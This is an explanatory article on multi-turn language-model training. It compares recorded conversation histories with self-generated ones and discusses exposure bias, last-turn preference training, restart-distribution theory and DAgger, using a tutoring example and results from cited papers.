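# Recorded versus self-generated conversation histories in multi-turn training

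## Where the earlier turns of a training conversation come from

A conversational language model bases each reply on the messages before it, so training it for multi-turn conversation requires earlier turns. Developers can take these from a dataset of finished conversations, in which people, another model or an older version of the same model wrote the assistant's side. They can also have the model being trained hold the conversation itself, then train it on the result. Only self-generated histories resemble actual use, where the model has written the earlier assistant turns itself unless the user switched models partway through. Recorded conversations are still a common basis for training because the model doesn't have to generate them.

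### A tutoring conversation with three replies

For example, a student wants to solve 3(x − 4) = 18. The assistant, acting as tutor, multiplies out the bracket to get 3x − 12 = 18 and asks what comes next. The student adds 12 to both sides and gets 3x = 30. The assistant agrees and asks for x. The student answers 10, and the assistant confirms it by substituting it into the equation. The conversation has six messages, three of them from the assistant.

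Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, give a notation that fits this directly. They write $x$ for a user message and $y$ for a reply, so the lesson is $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3, y_3$. The *history* at turn $h$ is everything before the reply at that turn:

$$s_h = (x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$$

The history of the tutor's third reply therefore has five messages, two of them written by the tutor. The *policy*, $\pi$, is the model seen as a rule that assigns a probability, $\pi(y_h \mid s_h)$, to every possible reply $y_h$ given a history $s_h$. The *horizon*, $H$, is the number of assistant turns, here three. A *reward* is a numerical score of how well things went. Gao and colleagues attach one reward to the whole conversation, so the tutor's first reply gets its score only after the third.

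The *roll-in* is the process that produces the conversation history up to the turn that training is about to change. The *rollout* is the continuation from there to the end, by the model and a user (or a program that simulates one). If training is about to change the tutor's second turn, the roll-in produces the first exchange and the student's 3x = 30, and the rollout covers the rest of the lesson.

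In *SEARNN* (2017), a method for training networks that generate text, the roll-in determines which situations the learner explores, and the rollout determines how each choice it could make there is scored. Researchers treated the two as separate settings well before chatbots. *Learning to Search Better Than Your Teacher* (2015) compares six combinations, in which either the learned policy or a reference policy does the roll-in, and either of those or a mixture of them does the rollout. Using different policies for the roll-in and rollout is easy with text, because a model can continue a partial conversation no matter who wrote the first part.

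### What training on a reply means

Supervised fine-tuning takes a reply $y_h$ from a dataset and minimises $-\log \pi(y_h \mid s_h)$, which raises the probability of each word of the reply in turn, given the history $s_h$. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes a weight of 0 or 1 that lets a developer turn off training on particular messages. A message with weight 0 remains in the history for later replies.

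Preference training starts from two candidate replies to the same history and a judgement about which is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to give preferred replies higher scores, and further training then pushes the policy towards replies that score well. Other methods skip the reward model and directly shift probability from the worse reply to the better one.

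In reinforcement learning, the model produces a reply and receives a reward either immediately or at the end of the conversation. Training then makes replies that led to high rewards more likely. RLHF is reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from human preferences.

In all of these, the history appears only to the right of the bar in $\pi(y_h \mid s_h)$. An update changes how probable a reply is *after that history*, and its effect after other histories depends on how well the change generalises. Standard descriptions can obscure this because they represent the whole history with one symbol. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents RLHF as a query $x$ with two candidate answers, and distinguishes an offline form, which has only a preference dataset collected beforehand, from an online form, which can collect new preferences during training.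 For the tutor's third reply, $x$ contains the entire lesson so far. Even in the online form, a developer could collect new preferences every day while taking every $x$ from the same old logs.

### Exposure bias, first for words

The mismatch between training a model on someone else's text and having it continue its own first drew attention in word-by-word prediction. Text generators are usually trained by *teacher forcing*, in which the model predicts each word of a reference text from the correct preceding words. When it generates text, it must predict from the words it has already produced. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, pointed out that an early mistake can therefore lead the model into situations that training never covered, where further mistakes are likely. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015),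 in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named the problem *exposure bias* because training exposes the model only to the data, never to its own predictions.

Bengio and colleagues also proposed an early remedy called scheduled sampling. Before each word, a coin flip decides whether the model receives the true previous word or its own guess, and the share of guesses rises during training. On image captions, this raised CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, from 89.5 to 92.1. When they used the model's own guesses from the start, the score fell to 49.7, which they attributed to the difficulty of learning the task at all under those conditions.

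Ranzato and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of mixing that matters just as much for conversations. The target stays the same even when the model's own words have changed the input. Suppose the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The next word in the reference is "walk", so training pushes the model to produce it a second time. In the tutoring example, the same flaw would mean training on the recorded third reply, which confirms x = 10, after a lesson in which the student got a different number.

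Researchers dispute how much damage exposure bias does at the word level. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to settle the question by treating text generation as imitation learning, the study of how to copy an expert's decisions. In this framing, teacher forcing is behaviour cloning, which copies the expert only in situations the expert reached, and generating text is a rollout of the learned policy. They compared a small GPT-2 model with one fine-tuned on the test corpus, which served as the expert. Error accumulation increased the small model's errors by about 39% when it sampled its words at random, and by about 61% when it always chose the most likely word. I would not apply those percentages to a current model, but the increase supports the theory.

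### Exposure bias for whole turns

The same mismatch arises in conversation, with replies in place of words. A model trained on recorded histories learns to reply after somebody else's earlier turns, but in use it has to reply after its own. Gao and colleagues call this *covariate shift*, the general term for a difference between the inputs in training and in use. Exposure bias is the case where the model's own outputs cause that difference.

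What makes the turn-level problem different is that a user answers in between. Within a reply, the next situation is simply the old text with one more word on the end. Between replies, another party adds a message, and Gao and colleagues write it as a random draw that depends on what the assistant has just said:

$$x_{h+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$$

Suppose the tutor makes a mistake in its first reply and multiplies out the bracket as 3x − 4 = 18. The student trusts it, reports 3x = 22, and later gets 7⅓ and is puzzled. The tutor's third reply then has to deal with unfamiliar messages from both the tutor and the student. It should go back and admit the mistake, but the recorded lesson contains no example of this. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a similar tutoring case in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*. In their account, a model trained only on clean expert histories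 lacks practice at recovering, so one mistake tends to lead to others, and the mismatch with those histories can grow over the turns.

Changing a turn can alter the rest of the conversation even when the new turn is correct. If the tutor had started by dividing both sides by 3 to get x − 4 = 6, the step would have been right, and arguably neater, but the student's next message would still have been different. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about clarifying questions, which can bring out constraints the user had not yet stated.

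A model's replies in a conversation can differ greatly from the recorded ones. In *Adaptive Bridge between Training and Inference for Dialogue Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared generated text with human references using BLEU, a score based on shared word sequences. The score was 27.38 for translation and 2.17 for replies on Reddit. They take the gap as a sign that exposure bias is severe in dialogue. It seems safer to read it as a measure of difference, since a good reply can share almost no words with the reference. A model's own history will therefore rarely look like the recorded one, even when its replies are good.

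An older example shows what happens when the assistant's turns change and the user's do not. *UBARv2* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), a paper on systems for tasks such as booking a restaurant, describes one that asks about the style of food and gets a price range in reply. One would expect this if the user's message came from a recording in which the system had asked about price. The paper's training method mixed the system's own running notes on what the user wanted into the recorded conversations, but left the user's messages unchanged. This modest amount of self-generated material raised a combined score for task completion and fluency modestly, from 93.8 to 95.0.

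An earlier reply can affect a later one through the model, which rereads it, or through the user, who reacts to it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of rereading in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took finished conversations in which a user revealed a task piece by piece, kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the model answer again. Across 2,973 conversations and five models, the final score rose by 0.027 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Filler of the same length as the original replies did about as well as the single word, so shortening the text does not seem to explain the improvement.

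They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone worse than the same task given in a single message. Most individual replacements changed nothing, but in 63.7% of the conversations at least one improved the result. That figure probably overstates the benefit of replacing replies, because many of these conversations had already scored zero and could not get worse. Still, a model's earlier replies evidently affect its later ones, sometimes for the worse, even before a user reacts to them. The experiment excludes the user's reaction by design, and that reaction causes much of the trouble in the tutoring example.

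### Three separate choices

In multi-turn training, a developer can separately choose the source of the earlier assistant turns, which replies the model is trained on, and the source of those replies. Much of the confusion about "multi-turn training" comes from conflating these choices. Text is *on-policy* if the current model produced it and *off-policy* if anything else did. The history can be off-policy while the trained reply is on-policy, or the reverse.

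The table applies the three choices to the tutoring conversation. The top row is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The other rows are set-ups that Gao and colleagues compared with each other, including their own method, REFUEL.

| Training set-up | Earlier assistant turns | Replies trained | Author of the trained reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, whole conversation | recorded | all three | dataset |
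| Last-turn, offline | recorded | third only | dataset |
| **Last-turn, mixed** | **recorded** | **third only** | **current model** |
| Last-turn, online | current model | third only | current model |
| Multi-turn, mixed | recorded | any one of the three | current model |
| REFUEL | current model | any one of the three | current model |

The row in bold is the one that people most often overlook. The model produces its own third reply, a reward model scores it, and the whole procedure looks on-policy. But both earlier tutor turns come out of a dataset. The model gets many attempts at finishing a lesson that somebody else taught, and none at finishing one that its own first reply sent off course. Wang and colleagues describe training of this sort as off-policy with respect to the histories, because it ignores how the model's own replies shape the histories it will have to deal with later.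 (A dataset may of course contain lessons that went wrong. The model then practises recovering from other tutors' mistakes, which may or may not resemble its own.)

"Multi-turn, mixed" uses a recorded history before the reply being trained. It is easy to misread for a similar reason, since it can train any turn and scores a reply by letting the model continue the lesson to the end. This produces plenty of self-generated conversation, but all of it comes after the reply being trained.

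The table omits one combination, a self-generated history followed by a reply from the dataset. This combination has the "I took a walk" problem again, and makes sense only if a person or a stronger model writes a fresh reply to suit the new history.

Comparing last-turn mixed with last-turn online best isolates how the author of the earlier assistant turns affects the resulting model, because both train the third reply and in both the current model writes it. The comparison is still imperfect, because once the tutor's turns change, the developer also has to decide where the student's messages come from. A user simulator, meaning a model that plays the student, can write them, but it makes errors of its own. Alternatively, the developer can keep the recorded questions in their original order whatever the assistant replies, as Gao and colleagues did in one of their experiments. In the lesson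 that went wrong, the student would then announce 3x = 30 straight after the tutor had written 3x − 4 = 18.

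## Training the final reply on recorded conversations

Last-turn training turns a log of finished conversations into separate exercises. Each exercise gives the model a conversation up to the assistant's last message and trains it to write only that message. This is the easiest way to apply single-reply training methods to multi-turn data, since those methods take an input and an output, and the earlier conversation can serve as the input. Gao and colleagues point out that Rafailov and colleagues did this with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues in their work on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used preference training method.

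### From a log to an exercise

In the tutoring lesson, the developer cuts the conversation after the student's answer of 10. The five messages up to that point become the input, and the model learns to write the tutor's third reply. The next step depends on what the dataset contains.

If the recorded data contains one good reply per history, the model can be trained to imitate it, with a loss weight of 0 on the two earlier tutor turns. Two replies to the same history can serve as a preference pair, for example one that checks the answer by substitution and one that only says "Correct!". The developer can also discard the logged reply, sample several new ones from the current model, and score them with a reward model. This method can use conversations that end poorly, because it needs only their history.

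Write $\mathcal{D}$ for the dataset, $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the better and worse reply, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. Imitation minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s_H,\,y_H)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi(y_H \mid s_H)\big]$$

DPO, the usual choice for pairs, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s_H,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid s_H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid s_H)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid s_H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid s_H)}\right)\right]$$

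where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour $y^+$ over $y^-$ more strongly than the frozen copy did. With sampled replies and a reward $r$, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s_H\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_H)}\big[r(s_H,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_H)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_H)\big)\Big]$$

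The KL term measures how far the model's reply probabilities have moved from those of the frozen copy, and $\beta$ controls how heavily training penalizes that change. In DPO, $\beta$ plays the same role.

### A conversation as a one-step problem

All three objectives draw the history from $\mathcal{D}$, so the model's replies don't affect which history comes next. Gao and colleagues call this a *contextual bandit*, a problem in which a learner sees a context, makes one choice, collects a reward and moves on to an unrelated context. Here the context is the whole lesson up to the student's last message, and the horizon shrinks from $H$ to 1.

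One consequence is that each history becomes its own little problem. The policy that maximises the sampled-reply objective has a closed form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid s)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{\,r(s,y)/\beta}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. How often $s$ occurs in the dataset appears nowhere in it. A model that could learn the right reply to every history separately would therefore lose nothing from a strange mix of histories, as long as each one turned up somewhere. Real models learn a shared rule from a limited sample. The dataset decides where that rule has to be accurate, and the model has to extrapolate everywhere else.

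The gradient, meaning the direction in which training pushes the model, makes it easier to see what the reduction leaves out. If the aim is a high reward for the whole conversation, the gradient is a sum with one term per assistant turn. The term for turn $h$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid s)\;Q_h^{\pi}(s,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $d_h^{\pi}$ is the distribution of histories that the model and its user produce together by turn $h$, and $Q_h^{\pi}(s,y)$ is the final reward to expect if the model gives reply $y$ to history $s$ and then carries on to the end. Last-turn training with sampled replies uses, apart from the KL term,

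$$\mathbb{E}_{s_H\sim\mathcal{D},\;y_H\sim\pi}\big[r(s_H,y_H)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_H\mid s_H)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ has replaced $d_H^{\pi}$, so the model never trains on histories it produced itself. The terms for turns 1 to $H-1$ are also gone, so early replies get no credit for what happens later.

### Missing histories and missing credit

People often run these two omissions together, but a method can repair either without the other.

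A clarifying question is the clearest example of the missing credit. Suppose the student opens with "I'm stuck on the one with the bracket", and the tutor can either explain how to multiply out a bracket or ask which step went wrong. A reward model that sees each reply alone might give the explanation 0.6 and the question 0.3, while lessons where the tutor explains first end with a score of 0.7 and lessons where the tutor asks first end with 0.9 (these numbers are made up). Asking is then the better choice, but last-turn training on a three-turn lesson never compares the two because it doesn't train the first reply.

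Cutting the log at every assistant turn gives the first reply some training, but with the wrong score. The reward model scores the tutor's question before the student has answered it, so training pushes the tutor towards explaining. To score the question properly, someone has to continue the lesson to the end and score the ending. Imitation is less exposed to this problem, since the model can copy a good tutor's question from the dataset even if nobody has worked out its value. But the developer has to train on the early replies too, and the model gets no signal about which of the questions it copied were worth asking.

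Continuing the conversation to the end does not supply the missing histories. In the earlier table, "multi-turn, mixed" fixes only the credit assignment, and "last-turn, online" fixes only the histories. Gao and colleagues tested both with a simulated user, and each did better on average than last-turn training with recorded histories and sampled replies.

### What a recording offers

One argument for recorded histories is that they contain messages a student really typed, including vague ones and ones that change the subject. Real data can be unpleasant to work with. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes capping prompts from WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot conversations, at 35% of the prompts for preference training. A footnote gives the reason as, "If you read Wildchat prompts for a month, you would too." Still, a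 language model asked to imitate a user would probably not invent most of that material.

A recorded conversation is also coherent, since the student who says 3x = 30 is reacting to the tutor turn in the log. Last-turn training preserves this coherence without a simulator, and the model has to write at most a few final replies per exercise.

The strongest theoretical argument for training on recorded conversations is that they can include situations the model would rarely reach on its own. For example, a tutoring model that usually teaches well will seldom meet a student who has been confused for six turns, so it gets little practice with such students if it trains only on its own lessons. With a recorded conversation, training can start at the point where the student is already confused.

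### The theory of where to start

This argument predates chatbots. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gave the learner a *restart distribution*, which lets training begin in situations the developer chooses instead of always at the task's normal starting point.

Their motivating example is a row of $n$ states with the goal at the right-hand end. In each state, two actions lead left and one leads right. A learner that picks at random takes about $3(2^n-n-1)$ steps to reach the goal from the left end, which is around $10^{15}$ for $n=50$. Until it gets there, it has no evidence that going right helps, so training on its own experience can't improve it. Starting some attempts near the goal removes this difficulty.

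A second example has two states and is perhaps closer to what happens with a competent chatbot. As the learner got better at staying in one state, it spent less time in the other, where it most needed practice, and so learned less about it. The share of time it spent there fell from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and its performance hardly changed for a long stretch.

Kakade and Langford also bounded how far the final policy can fall short of the best one:

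$$\text{shortfall}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{*}(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is how often training starts in situation $s$, and $d^*(s)$ is how often the best policy visits it. The number $\varepsilon$ limits how much the policy could still gain from better single choices, on average over the situations training reaches, and $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) sets the weight of later rewards. For recorded histories, the important term is the ratio at the end. If the best tutor spends 1% of its turns with badly confused students but training starts there only 0.01% of the time, the ratio is at least 100 and the guarantee is correspondingly weak. If training never starts there, this form of the bound gives no guarantee.

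They advised using prior knowledge of where an optimal policy tends to go. A log of tutoring lessons provides roughly that knowledge if the tutors were good, but may not if they were bad, however many lessons it contains. *Reinforcement Learning Reductions Analysis*, a web overview of this theory, lists the result as assuming an oracle for the optimal state distribution, which no chat log provides. *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018) covers later work that took starting situations from expert demonstrations, and proposes an alternative in which the learner restarts from its own best past attempts. For a chat model, that would mean keeping a store of recorded conversations and continually replacing them with better ones of its own.

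Bagnell, Kakade and colleagues, in *Policy search by dynamic programming*, turned the idea into a procedure that looks a lot like last-turn training with the rest of the job added. It takes a "base distribution", an estimate of how often a good policy visits each situation at each step, and trains backwards. For a tutor it would work like this:

1. Train the third reply on recorded histories with five messages.
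2. Train the second reply on recorded histories with three messages, and score each attempt by how the lesson ends when the newly trained third reply finishes it.
3. Train the first reply on recorded opening messages, with the trained second and third replies finishing the lesson.

Last-turn training is step 1 alone. Steps 2 and 3 supply the missing credit. The histories remain recorded throughout, and yet there is a guarantee. With rewards scaled so that a policy's value $V$ lies between 0 and 1, the trained policy satisfies

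$$V \;\ge\; V_{\text{good}} - T\varepsilon - T\,d(\mu,\mu_{\text{good}})$$

for any comparison policy "good" that the method could represent. $T$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed in each round of training, and $d$ measures how different the base distribution is from the situations the good policy actually visits. The guarantee fades with length. At a difference of 0.1, a three-turn lesson loses up to 0.3 from this source, and at ten turns the bound says nothing.

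Bagnell and colleagues trained a policy for a simulated two-legged robot, using a simpler controller that could already walk to generate the base distribution. Training from the situations this controller visited produced a policy with 31% less cost per step, so recordings of a mediocre policy were enough to produce a better one. In a maze, they began with a base distribution in which all positions were equally likely, and the resulting policy needed 55 steps in total. Self-generated experience helped here, since repeating the procedure with a base distribution taken from the newly trained policy reduced the total to 48, against a best possible 39.

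All of this theory assumes that the learner continues after the restart and is scored on what follows. The coverage argument therefore supports starting from recorded histories, but gives much less support to last-turn training, which stops after a single reply.

### A test on summaries

*Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to language models, which can restart from any piece of text. The method picks a random text from a dataset, cuts it at a random point, has the current model finish it, and trains on the score. Ordinary RLHF always starts from the prompt.

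They proved that, given enough data, this does about as well as any policy that the dataset *covers*. Coverage requires a limit on how much likelier the policy makes any complete text than the dataset's author does. For language, that limit can be enormous. A policy that doubled the probability of each of 50 words would have a ratio of $2^{50}$, again about $10^{15}$, and the bound multiplies the reward model's error by the square root of that ratio, so the theorem is useful mainly as a guide to direction.

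The proof also shows a benefit of recordings unrelated to exploration. The reward model was trained on recorded text and can reliably score only text that resembles it. Chang and colleagues warn that if the recordings contain only poor work, the reward model may not score good work correctly. Starting from recordings, and penalising the model being trained for moving far from its starting point, keeps training on text that the reward model can score reliably.

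The main experiment had a model with 2.8 billion parameters summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged its summaries against human ones.

| Training | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31.6% |
| DPO | 52.6% |
| PPO, always from the prompt | 62.3% |
| PPO, from partly written human summaries | 70.2% |

PPO is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the last row is the new method. The models in the last two rows had moved about equally far from the starting model, so the gain doesn't seem to come from allowing the new one to move further. Chang and colleagues also varied the share of attempts that began partway through a human summary. The win rate was 60.7% with none, 61.7% with a quarter, 66.5% with half, 64.3% with three quarters and 68.5% with all. Each figure comes from one training run, so the dip at three quarters probably means little. The advantage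 also carried over to news articles, where the new method scored 12.0% and ordinary PPO 8.5%.

Practising largely on other people's openings made the model better at writing summaries from the first word, which is the opposite of what someone worried about exposure bias might have expected. But these summaries were at most 53 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the restarts were within a single reply, with no user answering halfway through. The experiment supports the coverage argument for words, but it can't show that the same holds for turns, where a strange opening also changes what the other person says.

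### Continuing someone else's conversation

Another advantage of recorded histories is that they resemble what a model receives when a user switches to it mid-conversation, or when a service replaces its model while a long conversation is open. In both cases, as in last-turn training, the new model continues a history with replies it didn't write. Such a history would be unfamiliar to a model trained only on histories containing its own replies.

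Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *TurnWise*, though they had another purpose. In their benchmark, a model writes the last reply in a conversation whose earlier assistant turns come from a version of GPT-4. When they replaced those turns with ones from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the scores of six variants of Olmo 3 changed by no more than 2 percentage points. The quality of an inherited history seems to matter fairly little for these models. They never continued their own turns in the test, so it doesn't show how much worse they do with an inherited history than with their own.

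### Building a history backwards from the last message

*TurnWise* is mainly about training data, and it uses an extreme form of fixed history. Graf and colleagues start with one real prompt from WildChat, the seed, and make it the user's *last* message. GPT-4.1 then writes one to seven earlier user messages, each generated from the seed independently of the others. Some paraphrase the seed, as a user might when retrying after a bad answer, and others ask related questions, as a user might when exploring a topic. Graf and colleagues based these two patterns on reading more than 200 conversations with an earlier open model. The generated messages and a language model's replies to them form a history that leads up to the seed.

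In an ordinary synthetic conversation, each user message reacts to the previous reply, so a small change of subject at turn 2 becomes the starting point for turn 3. After eight turns, the conversation may be about something else. Stacking prevents this because every message is derived from the same seed. It also needs no live user simulator. The seed stays at the end, so any existing preference pair for it remains usable.

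The drawback is that the user never reacts to what the assistant says. If the assistant makes a mistake in its first reply, later user messages won't show any confusion about it. In the tutoring example, the student can't copy down 3x − 4 = 18 and get stuck. Stacked histories could teach a model to keep track of a long context, but they probably wouldn't teach it much about dealing with the consequences of what it said.

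Graf and colleagues compared stacked data with *self-talk*, in which a language model also plays the user and responds to the conversation so far. Despite the name, models other than the Olmo model being trained wrote the conversations in both datasets, so the study compared two ways of producing recorded histories.

They measured success with two comparisons, both judged by GPT-4.1. The first compares the model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request without the conversation, so a 50% win rate would mean the history did no harm. The second compares the model's end-of-conversation reply with GPT-4's reply to the request alone.

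| Training data for Olmo 3 7B | Against its own single-turn reply | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, no addition | 30.1% | 10.0% |
| + 10,000 stacked | 42.9% | 24.1% |
| + 10,000 stacked and self-talk mixed | 41.9% | 20.7% |
| + 20,000 mixed | 42.7% | 22.2% |
| Preference training, no multi-turn pairs | 35.0% | 37.4% |
| + 10,000 stacked | 41.2% | 39.1% |
| + 10,000 mixed | 40.9% | 38.7% |
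| + 20,000 mixed | 44.2% | 43.4% |

The additions clearly helped, but it is much less clear whether stacking beats self-talk. At equal size, the purely stacked data scored higher in all four comparisons, but its lead in preference training was less than half a point, and each score comes from a single run. No model was trained on self-talk alone. The benchmark also resembles the stacked data, because the user messages in both are self-contained requests related to a final prompt. A test in which users react to mistakes might well favour self-talk.

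In an appendix ablation, Graf and colleagues cut the mixed conversations down to a single turn and trained on those. The fine-tuned model's score against its own single-turn replies rose from 30.1% to 40.2%, compared with 41.9% for the full conversations. On that measure, most of the gain came from additional chat data and only a little from its having several turns. The extra turns mattered more against GPT-4, where the model scored 16.9% with the cut conversations and 20.7% with the full ones. Supervised training on 10,000 stacked conversations also lowered a score for following precise instructions from 81.3 to 76.7, and a score for general knowledge from 66.7 to 61.4. Preference training left both almost unchanged, so Graf and colleagues recommend either using it or having a strong model write the data.

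### What open recipes disclose

Olmo 3's preference data included synthetic conversations made by both self-talk and a method its report calls "synthetic context", which is essentially stacking. Last-turn training is partly a way to get clear preference labels. The two conversations in a multi-turn pair differ only in the last turn because, the report explains, if they differed in several places, it would be unclear which turn had led a judge to prefer one of them.

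The final replies came in pairs, written by two models of very unequal strength, such as Qwen 3 32B for the better reply and Qwen 3 0.6B for the worse. Earlier attempts with uniformly good models had brought no improvement, probably because the two replies were too similar for the model to learn from the difference. In the earlier table's terms, this method is "last-turn, offline". The description of the multi-turn data identifies the models that wrote the final replies but not the model that wrote the assistant's earlier turns.

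Self-talk and synthetic context each supply 5,000 of the roughly 150,000 preference pairs, or about 7% together, according to the data table reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a separate project that reused the recipe. Other categories, such as WildChat, may also contain multi-turn conversations, though Graf and colleagues describe the WildChat portion of the supervised data as mostly single-turn. They say that open recipes in general are also mostly single-turn, and that developers have included multi-turn data without much systematic thought about what it contributes.

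That second project followed Olmo 3's supervised and preference stages but left out the reinforcement learning, so it also adopted another team's decisions about who should write the earlier turns. Anyone who builds on an open dataset adopts such decisions too.

A report can mention the source of its data without saying where the conversation history came from. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which covers the previous generation of the same models, describes its preference data as on-policy. As with "last-turn, mixed", this may be true only of the candidate replies. Readers can't tell unless they are told separately who or what wrote the earlier assistant turns. They need the same information from closed developers, whose practice can't be inferred from one family of open models.

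## How a mismatch in early turns grows over a conversation

A model trained on other people's early turns will eventually have to continue from a turn that none of them would have written. It may recover after one poor reply, but if it doesn't, the early mistake can spoil every later reply, which does more harm in long conversations than in short ones. Most of the theory about recorded histories concerns whether the model recovers, and it comes from imitation learning for robots and games.

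### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that when a learner copies an expert, its loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose an expert tutor always gives the same reply to a given history, and a model has learned to copy those replies. When the history comes from the tutor's own lessons, the model's reply differs from the tutor's with probability $\varepsilon$ at each turn. A turn has a loss of 1 if it goes wrong and 0 otherwise.

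Until the model first departs from the expert, all its replies match, so the lesson is one the expert could have given. The chance that the first departure falls on any particular turn is therefore at most $\varepsilon$. After that, the history contains a reply the expert would not have written, and $\varepsilon$ tells us nothing about how the model behaves there. In the worst case, every remaining turn goes wrong. A first departure at turn $h$ then costs $H-h+1$ turns, and the expected total is at most

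$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-h+1)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

If mistakes had no effect on later turns, the total would be $\varepsilon H$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$ and ten turns, that is 0.2 bad turns, compared with 1.1 when mistakes do affect later turns. The result is usually stated as $\varepsilon H^2$, which also covers a model with an average error rate of $\varepsilon$ whose errors are all in its opening reply.

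Some problems really are this bad. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts a sequence one item at a time. It has error rate $\varepsilon$ when it sees the correct previous item, and when it has to use its own previous output it makes

$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon}+\frac12$$

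mistakes on average. The same formula describes a process in which one slip makes every later item wrong until a second slip happens to put things right. For $\varepsilon=0.01$ and ten items it gives 0.52 mistakes, where the bound allows 0.55.

### How much recovery changes

The worst case assumes that the model never gets a conversation back on track. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose a lesson is either on track or off track. At each turn, a lesson that is on track has a 5% chance of going off track, and one that is off track has some chance of being repaired at the next turn. The table gives the expected number of bad turns.

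| Chance of repair at the next turn | 10 turns | 20 turns | 40 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 7.8 | 23.4 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Mistakes do not carry over | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

If the tutor never repairs a slip, doubling the lesson from 10 to 20 turns more than triples the number of bad turns. With an even chance of repair at each turn, the number only about doubles. Recovery can also matter more than accuracy. A tutor who slips 2.5% of the time but never recovers averages 1.3 bad turns in ten, compared with 0.8 for a tutor who slips 5% of the time but repairs half of the slips at the next turn.

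Training on good recorded lessons directly reduces how often the model makes mistakes. But if the recorded tutors never made mistakes, any ability the model has to correct its own must come from elsewhere, such as earlier training on other text.

The tutor is also more likely to correct the error if the student says "that can't be right" than if the student copies down 3x − 4 = 18 and carries on.

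### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to practise repair. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works like this for a tutor:

1. Train the model on lessons given by the expert.
2. Let the model give some lessons itself.
3. At every turn of those lessons, ask the expert what it would have said there.
4. Add these histories and expert replies to the dataset, retrain on everything collected so far, and go back to step 2.

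At the end, the developer keeps the version that does best on validation. In early rounds, the expert can also write some of the replies during the lessons, because a barely trained model gets into situations that it will rarely meet once it has improved. This mixing resembles scheduled sampling, but DAgger gets a new answer for each new history, so it avoids the "I took a walk" problem.

The benefit comes from measuring the error rate on different histories. Write $\varepsilon'$ for how often the model disagrees with the expert on histories from the model's *own* lessons, and $u$ for the most that one wrong reply can cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Now imagine a series of lessons in which the expert takes over after turn 0, after turn 1, and so on up to turn $H$. Each lesson differs from the one before in a single reply, which the model writes on a history of its own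 making and after which the expert finishes the lesson. That reply disagrees with the expert's a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of the time on average, at a cost of at most $u$. The $H$ comparisons lead from a lesson given entirely by the expert to one given entirely by the model, so

$$\text{extra cost}\;\le\;u\,H\,\varepsilon'$$

This bound grows in proportion to $H$ if $u$ stays small, meaning a good tutor could correct the mistake within a few turns. A wrongly expanded bracket is probably such a mistake. But if the tutor gives away the answer to an exercise the student was meant to solve, no later turn can undo it, and $u$ may be as large as the number of turns left. The bound is then quadratic in $H$ again, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than the one for plain copying.

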